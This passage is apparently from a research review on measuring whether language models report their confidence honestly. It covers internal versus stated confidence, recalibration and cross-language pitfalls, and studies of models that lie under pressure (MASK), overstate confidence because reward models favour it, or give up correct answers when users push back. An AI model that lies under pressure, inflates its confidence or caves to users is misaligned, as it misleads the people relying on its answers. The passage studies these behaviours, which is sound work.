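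$$\text{Brier} \approx \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b-\bar{a})^2 \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

The first sum is the miscalibration penalty and the second is resolution. The table gives the results after recalibration for the 842 questions with all three signals.

| Signal | Miscalibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
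| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models were right on 28.15% of these questions, so the last term is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.202 for every signal. For stated confidence, 0.002 − 0.032 + 0.202 gives 0.172. The difference from the reported 0.171 comes from rounding and grouping the answers into bins.

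The three miscalibration penalties differ very little. The differences in resolution are about five times as large and decide the ranking.

### Cutoffs and recalibration

Ghosh and colleagues also sorted 831 answers by whether recalibrated stated confidence and agreement among samples were above or below 0.5. They found 90 cases of "excessive hedging" (low stated confidence, high agreement) and only 9 of "performative certainty" (high stated confidence, low agreement). Taken at face value, these counts mean the models understated their confidence ten times as often as they overstated it. That would be surprising, because when asked for a number, they usually gave 90 or higher.

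The researchers point out that the ratio depends largely on the cutoff. The models were often wrong, so recalibration lowered their stated confidence. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and question set, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.5, so those combinations couldn't produce any cases of performative certainty, whatever the models had said. All 90 cases of excessive hedging came from two combinations, and all 9 cases of performative certainty came from one. Without a cutoff, stated confidence was on average 0.006 below agreement among samples, so there was no general tendency in either direction.

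Calling a low recalibrated score "hedging" is also misleading. Suppose a model calls its answer "certain", answers with that label are right 40% of the time, and 60% of its samples agree. Recalibration turns "certain" into 0.40, so the model appears to understate its confidence by 20 points. But the user saw the word "certain", which, read as 100%, overstates the agreement among samples by 40 points. Recalibrated scores can show how informative a model's stated confidence is, but not whether the model overclaimed, because the model never expressed those scores.

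Recalibrating the internal signal is easier to justify, because raw scores often aren't on the right scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), for example, treats P(True) as a probability of being correct only after it has been recalibrated on questions with known answers. In the bridge example, suppose answers with a P(True) near 0.88 are right 60% of the time. The recalibrated value is then 0.60, so the stated 70% goes from underclaiming by 18 points to overclaiming by 10.

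However, the 0.60 comes from an answer key that the model didn't have when it replied. If researchers recalibrated every signal in the table this way, and none of them could separate right answers from wrong ones on questions about bridges, every value would become 0.60 and the choice of signal would no longer matter. The test would then measure the model's accuracy instead of whether the model reports its own state.

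### Accuracy also depends on measurement

The accuracy standard avoids the choice of an internal signal, but measured accuracy can depend on the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models on five tasks, with five versions of the prompt for each, in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. Llama 3.2 3B identified the topic of a news item correctly 75% of the time when the instruction was next to the text, but 28% of the time when it came earlier in the prompt. If the model had said "70% sure" each time, it would have been underconfident by 5 points with the first layout and overconfident by 42 points with the second.

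The rule for marking answers had a similar effect. When five models reasoned before answering science questions, the researchers' software scored their accuracy at 10% to 20% because it looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. A rule that also searched for a letter elsewhere in the same replies scored their accuracy at 47% to 71%.

They found another hidden choice in how token confidence is defined for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the letter "B" a probability of 0.30, the other answer letters 0.10 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. Token confidence in "B" is 0.30 if we use the raw probability, but 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 if we count only the answer letters. A stated confidence of 70% overclaims by 40 points under the first definition but roughly matches the second. Across 125 combinations of model, task and prompt, switching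 definitions changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. Part of this came from a mismatch between two of the researchers' scoring rules, but the average change was still 0.114 after they removed the mismatch.

The gap between stated and token confidence also varied with the task. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above their token confidence and had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE). On the four easier tasks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token confidence, or better. Results from MMLU-Pro therefore don't show that a model exaggerates in general.

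Some replies contain no usable confidence number, and leaving them out can distort the result. Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in 0.2% of replies to one version of a sentiment question, but in at least 94% of replies to three other versions. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the lowest rate to 32%. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination with fewer than 80% readable replies from their averages for stated confidence, and they recommend reporting the share of readable replies for each prompt.

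### The same models in other languages

A verdict reached in English may not hold for users who write in another language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared stated and token confidence in seven models, using exam questions professionally translated from English into 16 African languages. All instructions stayed in English.

| Exam questions | English | African languages |
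|---|---|---|
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.231 | 0.561 |
| ECE of token confidence | 0.231 | 0.429 |
| Same answer under both prompts | 90% | 73% |

The two signals were equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was worse by 0.132 in the African languages. The difference ranged from near zero for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.286 for Llama 3.1 8B.

For the comparison in the last row, Grimbly used one prompt to measure token confidence and another to ask for stated confidence. In the African languages, the models chose different answers under the two prompts 27% of the time. In those cases, a mismatch between stated and token confidence isn't misreporting, because the two are about different answers. When Grimbly kept only the questions with the same answer under both prompts, stated confidence was still worse calibrated by 0.105, so different answers don't explain most of the gap. But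 on a second task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token confidence after the same restriction. The gap therefore depends on the task as well as the language.

Language is also hard to separate from difficulty, because the models were about twice as accurate in English. Grimbly compared the African-language answers with only the hardest English questions, chosen to make overall accuracy equal. Stated confidence was still worse calibrated in the African languages, by 0.030, but token confidence was now better calibrated there, by 0.094. Even at equal accuracy, then, whether calibration is worse in English or in the African languages depends on the signal.

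Recalibrating each language separately made both signals look well calibrated. In the African languages, the ECE fell to about 0.05 for token confidence and 0.04 for stated confidence. But the ranking of answers by confidence didn't change, so users were no better able to tell which to trust. If a model answered only the questions on which its token confidence was highest, it could answer just 7.5% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate, about the same as before recalibration.

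### What an honesty verdict must report

"The model overclaimed" is too vague for anyone to check. For the bridge reply, a checkable verdict would include the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal | Token confidence, as the geometric mean over the answer's tokens |
| Context | The full prompt that produced the reply, and the position where the answer began |
| Metric | Stated confidence minus token confidence for this claim |
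| Threshold | Differences of up to 10 points count as a match |
| Recalibration | None, for either number |

On these terms, the stated 70% matches a token confidence of 0.73. Someone who thinks sampling consistency is the model's real confidence can reject the choice of signal without disputing the measurement. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities, stated confidence and behavioral signals are not interchangeable, and that even which tokens are chosen to represent the answer affects the score.

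The threshold should be fixed in advance and allow for the variation caused by rewording the request. Meyer and colleagues found average changes of 4 to 8 points from rewording alone, so the 5-point tolerance in the opening table was too strict. The 10-point tolerance used here is safer, though a less stable model would need a wider one.

For claims about many replies, the metric should match the claim. The average signed difference between stated confidence and the signal can support a claim that a model generally overclaims, while a correlation can show only whether the two rise and fall together. Researchers should also report the share of replies with no readable confidence and give results for each language separately. For conversations, they should say which turn they measured, because *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the signals' ranking by AUROC changed from one turn to the next.

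If researchers recalibrate, they should say which score they changed, which questions they used and whether those questions came from the same context. They should also give the raw result, because the user read only the raw stated confidence.

Some verdicts depend much less on these choices. If the model had written "I'm 99% sure", its stated confidence would have been more than 10 points above every value in the opening table, including P(True), so a critic could call the reply overconfident without deciding which signal is the model's real confidence.

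## When a gap is overclaiming and when it is miscalibration

Suppose researchers agree on which internal signal is a model's confidence. For the bridge, the signal is 0.60, but the model writes "I'm 90% sure". The model has overstated its confidence, but that alone doesn't make it dishonest. If nothing connects the 90% to the 0.60, the 90% may be a separate, badly calibrated estimate instead of a false report of the signal.

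Four tests could help to tell dishonesty from a faulty readout:

- Access: could the model have used the signal when it spoke?
- Use: does the model act on the lower confidence elsewhere?
- Motive: does the gap grow when confidence pays, or when the claim is the model's own?
- Selection: did training favor the overstatement?

### Access

A mismatch is a misreport only if the model could have used the signal when it spoke.

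Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, describes a signal that two models may have been unable to use. The models chose the name of the dish in each of 100 photographs from four options. Ferdous repeated the task with six kinds of image damage, such as blur and poor light, at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. Its stated confidence usually separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance, while its token confidence had an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. The other model rarely gave a readable number for its confidence.

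Many of these results come from very few errors. Qwen2-VL was correct on 99% of the undamaged photographs, so its AUROC of 0.92 there depends on a single mistake. Under severe glare it made about 13 mistakes, and the AUROC was 0.91 for token confidence and 0.69 for stated confidence. In very dark photographs, its accuracy fell to 22%, but it still stated 87% confidence on average. Its token confidence barely fell either and was little better than chance at finding the errors. The model was therefore mainly miscalibrated on these photographs, because it had almost no internal sign of its errors to report.

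In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence numbers in two models with 3 billion parameters to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting less than 0.6% of the models' connections removed 74% to 79% of their internal preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. Adjusting ten components reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.57 to 0.02 on one question set. This looks like a faulty readout, since largely the same components were involved across question sets. But the researchers made the same adjustment for every answer, so the improvement doesn't show that these components were hiding a better estimate for each answer.

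*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) provides stronger evidence for such an estimate. Researchers rewarded a model for correct answers and subtracted a Brier penalty for its stated confidence. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that always wrote "36%" would score 0.230, so the trained model could tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers infer that the signal existed before this training, but the model may not have been able to use it then, so its worse confidence reports before training don't show that it was concealing what it knew.

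Training a model to confess is another way to probe access, because it encourages the model to disclose what it can. Yona, Geva and Matias report that Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess to intentional safety violations, but the ability didn't carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't learn to report errors it doesn't represent internally, which would make these hallucinations honest mistakes. The same result could occur if a model represented some of its errors but the training never connected that representation to its words.

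A drawback of the access test is that a developer could clear a model of dishonesty by cutting the link between its words and its internal signals. A developer who knew that the model's stated confidence was inflated would still be at fault.

### Use

The historian who said "90%" but turned down a favorable bet gave evidence of a lower credence. Models sometimes do something similar. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it gave a number, but in only 27% when it could abstain. Small Qwen models passed on many questions for which they had stated confidence of 90 or higher. If the lower confidence guides a model's choices, it is harder to dismiss as a statistic that only researchers can see.

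However, declining to answer depends on caution as well as confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its recalibrated token confidence was about 77%. A model with that threshold could sincerely write "70%" and still withhold its answer. When steering Gemma's hidden states changed how often it abstained, an estimated 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence between answering and abstaining, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. Researchers therefore need to know a model's threshold, or set the payoffs themselves, before they infer its confidence from its choices.

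A speaker can also act on a lower confidence without knowing they have it. The historian had the lower confidence but was sincerely mistaken about how confident they were.

### Motive

A model's overstatement would look less like miscalibration if it appeared mainly when the model had something to gain. Similarly, a faulty shop scale should read too heavy whether the shopkeeper is buying or selling, so customers have reason to suspect him if it does so only when he is selling.

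Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether models favor their own answers. They presented each option from multiple-choice exam questions either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The model then rated how likely that option was to be correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher its confidence was when the answer appeared to be its own.

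| Measure | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated as a percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated in words | 26.8 | 22.2 |

P(True), an internal signal, also rose. If P(True) is the model's confidence, the gap between the stated percentage and that confidence grew by only 2.3 points in the open models and 3.6 points in GPT-5.2. Most of the extra confidence in the percentages therefore came from miscalibrated confidence, which the models reported fairly faithfully, rather than from overclaiming. The gap grew more for confidence stated in words, by 11.0 and 14.6 points, although those figures depend on how the researchers converted words into numbers.

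Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the effect to self-consistency. A model may treat the fact that it gave an answer as evidence for that answer, much as people trust a note in their own handwriting because they assume they had a reason for writing it. This explanation doesn't require a wish to impress anyone. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, should have the opposite effect and make models more confident in the user's answers.

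Experimenters can test for a motive more directly by changing what a model stands to gain from a claim without changing the evidence for it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this for plain statements.

### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the claim is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model then extracts the position taken in the pressured reply.

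Ren and colleagues count a model's reply as a lie if its position differs from the model's belief, and they measure accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that believes the bridge opened in 1933 but writes 1931 to please a client has lied, whichever year is correct.

Among ten prominent models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but to lie more often, with rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. A test of accuracy alone would have missed the trend in honesty. When the researchers later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 84% of the time, so in many of these cases the model could report the lie.

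The method works less well for degrees of confidence, because it reduces both the belief and the statement to a single position. Suppose a model names 1931 in 60% of its neutral answers. If the answers are independent, all three will name 1931 only 22% of the time. When they do, the method records 1931 as the model's belief, and "1931, I'm absolutely certain" counts as honest because the year matches. If the three answers disagree, the method records "no belief", and the same reply can't count as a lie. The method misses the inflated certainty in both cases. The benchmark wouldn't detect a dishonest hedge either, because it counts noncommittal replies such as "some people say 1931" as evasions.

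Ren and colleagues also build the intent to mislead into their examples instead of measuring it in the model. A graded version of the test could compare the model's stated confidence with and without pressure. If a model writes "60%" when asked neutrally and "90%" when a client wants reassurance, while its internal signal stays at 0.60, the change would be good evidence of a motive. It would also suggest that the model has access to that signal, since its answer matches the signal when there is no pressure.

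### Honest answers from a divided credence

A graded test must also specify which question the model is answering. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that an agent who gives some credence to several answers can interpret a question about a fact in at least four ways. For example, the agent might give a credence of 0.40 to the bridge having opened in 1931, 0.35 to 1933 and 0.25 to 1937.

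| What the question asks for | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| A year the agent believes to be right | "There isn't one", if belief requires a credence above 0.5 |
| The agent's credences | "40% for 1931, 35% for 1933 and 25% for 1937" |
| The expected value | "About 1933" |
| The agent's best guess | "1931" |

The expected value is the credence-weighted average of the years, 0.40 × 1931 + 0.35 × 1933 + 0.25 × 1937 = 1933.2. An agent can therefore honestly answer "1931" or "about 1933" without changing its credences about the bridge.

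Friedl and colleagues define honesty by the best guess. An answer $y$ is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world:

$$\Pr_A(Y = y) \geq \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

$\Pr_A$ is the agent's credence, given what it has observed. The paper chooses this definition because chatbots usually assert facts instead of listing probabilities, and says it would have to change for the other readings. By this standard, an unhedged "1931" is honest at a credence of 0.40, although a reader may take it to mean near certainty. The definition doesn't excuse "1931, I'm 90% sure" at the same credence, because that reply also answers the question about credences, and answers it incorrectly.

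### Selection

Evaluators can also examine why a model made a statement without asking what it believes. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit", with little or no optimization for truth. They make this more precise by considering what the system would have said if, for example, the facts or its earlier information had been different. In a lie, the statement depends heavily on what benefits the speaker and hardly at all on the facts. A sales system could meet this definition by learning which sentences sell hats, even if it had no beliefs about hats.

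We can apply the definition to confidence by replacing "false" with "too high". A stated 90% then counts as a lie if claims stated at 90% are right much less often than that, the model writes high numbers because they earned it rewards, and little in its training pushed those numbers toward accuracy. A model can meet these conditions without having a credence, or even an internal signal.

Some common training methods reward confidence. Developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models consistently scored the same reply higher when it came with a higher confidence number, whether people had preferred or rejected that reply.

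When confidence is expressed in words, the bias is mainly against doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human preferences used to train such models showed a bias against hedges but no preference for emphatic certainty. Training on these preferences may therefore teach a model to omit hedges such as "I think", but not to add phrases such as "I'm certain".

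*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is relevant to the requirement that little in training favors truth. Its "Bullshit Index" measures a model's indifference to whether its statements are true. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses reward models, significantly increased what the paper, following Frankfurt, calls bullshit.

Training can also raise the internal signal along with the stated number. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Wrong answers with a token confidence of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after instruction tuning, rising from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B. Part of the increase came from prompting the base and tuned models differently, but in the three model families tested with the same kind of plain prompt, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as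 many of these errors.

Huang and colleagues also changed the training. Direct preference optimization, a common method, widens the difference between the probabilities a model gives to preferred and rejected replies. Limiting this widening cut confident errors by up to 35% in Mistral 7B, which suggests that the method was causing some of them. If a tuned model writes "95%" beside one of these errors, there is no gap to explain under the other three tests, but the answer can still fail the selection test, which depends on how the excessive confidence arose.

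One objection is that this test counts too many overstatements as lies. People who grew up being praised for sounding sure aren't lying every time they overstate their confidence. Evans and colleagues accept that self-serving biases can produce weak versions of the same pattern in people, and they don't call all of these lies. They adopt the wider definition for AI because selection could have a much stronger effect on AI systems. But they don't say how strong a bias must be to count as a lie, which matters when a reward favors overstatement only slightly.

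*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyzes a reward of this kind. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right and it states confidence $c$, its expected reward is

$$E(c) = \frac{(pk+1)\ln(ck+1) - ck}{(k+1)\ln(k+1) - k}$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The expected reward is highest when $c = p$, so accurate reporting is still the best policy. But with $k = 10$ and $p = 0.6$, a model loses 0.031 by saying "90%" and 0.056 by saying "30%", although both are wrong by 30 points. Training with this reward would discourage overstatement, but less strongly than understatement. It would be a stretch to call the result a lie.

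The selection test can also miss misleading statements that training didn't favor. A reward that depends only on whether answers are correct favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. If a model had learned from human text to habitually write "90%", that reward wouldn't strengthen or weaken the habit, so the test would miss it.

Friedl and colleagues prove a related limit on judging a model by the feedback it received. Even if evaluators make no mistakes during training, a model may become dishonest by learning to say what they would accept instead of what it believes. Both policies earn the same reward until the model is asked a question the evaluators would get wrong.

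### One reply, four verdicts

In a fuller version of the invented bridge example, a model writes "1931. I'm 90% sure" while its internal confidence is 0.60. Researchers run all four tests.

| Test | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raising or lowering the internal signal doesn't change the stated 90% | Faulty readout |
| Use | With known payoffs, the model bets as if its confidence were 0.60 | Overclaiming |
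| Motive | The gap stays at 30 points when the user supplies the date or confidence earns a reward | Faulty readout |
| Selection | An earlier version wrote "65%", and preference training raised the number without making the model more accurate | Overclaiming |

The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The betting shows that the model acts on a confidence of 0.60, which strengthens the case that the 90% overstates its confidence. It doesn't show that the model could have written "60%". The training history explains where the exaggeration came from and gives the developer a reason to fix it, but the model may have had no way to avoid it.

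Whether a model is being dishonest in the ordinary sense should depend mostly on whether its internal confidence signal can affect the number it states. If the signal can't, the model isn't concealing its confidence when it writes "90%", however much training favored that number. The developer has a weaker excuse, particularly after seeing these results.

Access alone wouldn't prove dishonesty either, since a model could have a usable signal and use it badly. But suppose engineers connect the signal to the model's words, and the model starts writing "60%" in neutral conversations but still writes "90%" to users who want reassurance. The access and motive tests would then also indicate overclaiming, and a faulty readout would no longer be a plausible explanation.

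## Giving up a correct answer under user pushback

Suppose a model correctly says that the bridge opened in 1931. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without giving any evidence, and the model answers, "You're right, I apologise. It opened in 1933." Pushback (a message that disputes or questions an answer) is a useful test for the different views of honest confidence because the model's words change sharply, and researchers can check whether anything else has changed too.

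### How often models give in

Laban and colleagues introduced the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (2023). A model answers a question, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the model answers again. Ten models changed their answers 46% of the time on average across seven tasks. They were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but their accuracy still fell. The most effective wording of the challenge lowered accuracy by almost three times as much as the least effective.

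Rates published in 2026 vary widely with the model and the user's message. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The models changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts when the user replied, "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." When the user asserted the opposite verdict, they changed 15% to 34%, and in 13% to 27.5% of all trials they went from right to wrong.

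Newer models still have this problem. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models on 240 short moral stories. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the verdict changes that would have happened anyway. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of objection added to the share of changed verdicts.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
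|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How easily an opposing opinion changes a model's verdict is almost unrelated to how easily a bare challenge does. The correlation between the two rankings of models, averaged over several wordings of each objection, was −0.01. Both kinds of objection had much larger effects on stories where the model's own verdict varied between attempts.

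Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that SycEval, a well-known benchmark, also mixed up objections that name an alternative answer with objections that don't. Its developers reported that models cave more to objections that arrive before they answer than to objections that arrive afterwards. But at the two mildest of the benchmark's four strengths of objection, only the early objections name an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added late objections that name one, and found that naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the early ones caused less caving in three of the five conditions tested.

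On the same 36 questions, moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question raised the flip rate by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 8 in another. A single flip rate therefore can't measure how readily a model gives in to users in general.

### Separating the objection from the answer it supplies

In *Not One Belief*, Duc-Vinh Tran tests the effect of what the user does (asking again, agreeing or objecting) separately from the effect of any answer the user supplies. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then continued each conversation with different messages, keeping the first answer fixed.

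| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, with advice not to change unless sure | 5 | 0 |
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 |
| Agrees with the answer | 8 | 2 |
| Objects, naming no answer | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |

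Most of the losses in the last row are scoring errors, where the software failed to recognize a correct answer in a different form. The low figure in the first row is partly due to the advice not to change.

Tran concludes that the model changes its answer in response to the answer a user states, not the objection. This is right for corrected errors. In all the full-size tests that Tran retained, which covered several models and question sets, stating the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. The conclusion is less convincing for right answers that the model gave up, since an objection containing no answer overturned 60% of right answers, almost as many as the 65% overturned by a wrong answer stated without an objection.

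It is also odd that objecting and stating a wrong answer did less damage than stating the wrong answer alone. The longer message gives the same wrong answer and adds that the model is mistaken, so a model weighing what the user said should have been swayed at least as much. This message overturned 56 right answers from Llama-3-8B but only 8 from Phi-4 on the same number of trivia questions.

Errors that remained after one request to answer again were rarely corrected without new content. Of 81 such errors, repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

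### Four signals on the same transcripts

Tran measured four confidence signals before and after the second message, for four of the eight messages. The later measurements apply to the model's new answer, even when it matched the original.

| Average change | Stated confidence | Token confidence | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
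| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Tran, who calls token confidence "sequence likelihood", trained the probe to predict whether first answers were correct, then left it unchanged.

After the persuasion attempt in the third row, token confidence was about the same as before, but P(True) fell by an average of 0.85 on the 30 answers that flipped from right to wrong. Since P(True) can't start above 1, the model gave its new answers an average probability of at most about 0.15 of being true.

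P(True) drops whenever a user contradicts the model, but it drops much more on the answers on which the model gave in. It fell by 0.17 on the wrong answers that stayed wrong, and the published averages imply a fall of about 0.14 on the 89 right answers that the model kept.

P(True) also remained the best guide to which answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.85 before the persuasion and 0.86 after it, while token confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and the probe fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73, but its values were far too low throughout. They averaged 0.28 before the persuasion, when 59% of answers were right, and 0.10 after it, when 44% were. Someone who read the stated confidence along with the answers would have seen that the model gave up its answers but claimed very little confidence in the new ones.

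The results for P(True) under persuasion come from one model and one set of questions. Tran also did not measure the internal signals for the bare wrong answer or the empty objection, which most often made a model give up a correct answer.

### Whether the model still knows the right answer

P(True) showed that Qwen2.5-7B could usually recognize its new answer as wrong after giving in. This supports half of the claim, often made and put bluntly in the title of *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), that a model which gives in still knows the right answer. But a model can reject 1933 without still favoring 1931, and other signals give different results.

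The probe moved the other way, falling by 0.35 on right answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave up and rising by 0.27 on wrong answers that the model kept under persuasion. Tran therefore describes the probe as tracking the answer the model keeps instead of the truth. This interpretation fit models other than Qwen2.5-7B, the main model, poorly. When Tran scored only questions that the probe hadn't seen in training, the rise on wrong answers that the model kept remained in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Llama-3-8B. It was close to zero in Qwen2-7B, reversed in Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and inconsistent in Qwen2.5-14B.

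Tran had also preregistered a prediction that the probe would forecast correctness after persuasion better than stated confidence would. Its advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, so the probe doesn't provide good evidence of preserved knowledge either.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the right answer at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the models processed multiple-choice questions. The user gave a wrong opinion in the same prompt as the question, so the model had no earlier answer to abandon. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama, the user's answer took a clear lead at about layer 19 of 32.

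Gupta and colleagues describe this as a late override of an internal representation that was already correct. But Wang and colleagues found that when the user gave an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer at any layer, apparently because the opinion prevented it. When they replaced a late hidden state with the one from a prompt without the opinion, the model agreed with the user less, which shows that the late state matters. In Llama, though, they replaced the state at the last layer, so the test gives little evidence of where the change began.

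Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* that, at about layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, information about the user's opinion reached the position where the model would answer. This was several layers before the model retrieved an answer. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, carried this information there. Disabling a small set of these heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion.

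Only 4 of the 10 most influential early heads were the same for "Are you sure?" as for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer after the challenge, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding the right answer preserved during a reversal. But the researchers kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, so the right answer was always the one it had already written. The heads may have encoded what the model said before rather than what is true, and this test can't distinguish the two.

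When a model reasons at length, its shift to a user's wrong answer can be visible in the reasoning. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tracked answer probabilities sentence by sentence in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested a wrong answer about tectonic plates. The model's probabilities favored the right answer until its fifth sentence, which mentioned the tsunami, and then shifted to the user's answer. Agreement with the user generally built up during the reasoning and wasn't fixed by the prompt. By the time such a model replies, its token probabilities no longer favor the right answer, so we can't say the reply overrode them.

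*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a similar shift in hidden states. Information that a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Representations of general knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same.

Models may also have an internal feature for giving in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared hidden states when a model gave up a right answer and when it kept one. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the difference reduced the flip rate on held-out questions from 17.8% to 13.0%, which left about three quarters of the reversals. The procedure had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and they found no usable feature of this kind in models below 7 billion parameters.

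The claim that "the model still knows" is therefore too general. The evidence supports it best for one signal, P(True), in one model, just after the model has given in. Other signals shift to favor the new answer, and in some experiments the right answer was not ahead even before the pushback.

### How far a disagreement should move a speaker

A change of answer isn't a fault in itself. People do sometimes know when a local bridge opened, and they object more often to wrong dates than to right ones. An objection is therefore evidence, even without a reason attached. Bayes' rule gives the amount, where $O$ is the user's objection:

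$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid O)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid O)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(O \mid \text{right})}{P(O \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a calibrated speaker is 90% confident that the answer is 1931, which is odds of 9 to 1. Users object to 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so an objection divides the odds by four. The new odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69% confidence, so the speaker should sound less sure but still say 1931. An objection would bring the speaker's confidence below 50% only if users were more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If the same user just asks "Are you sure?" again, the speaker's confidence should hardly change, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right.

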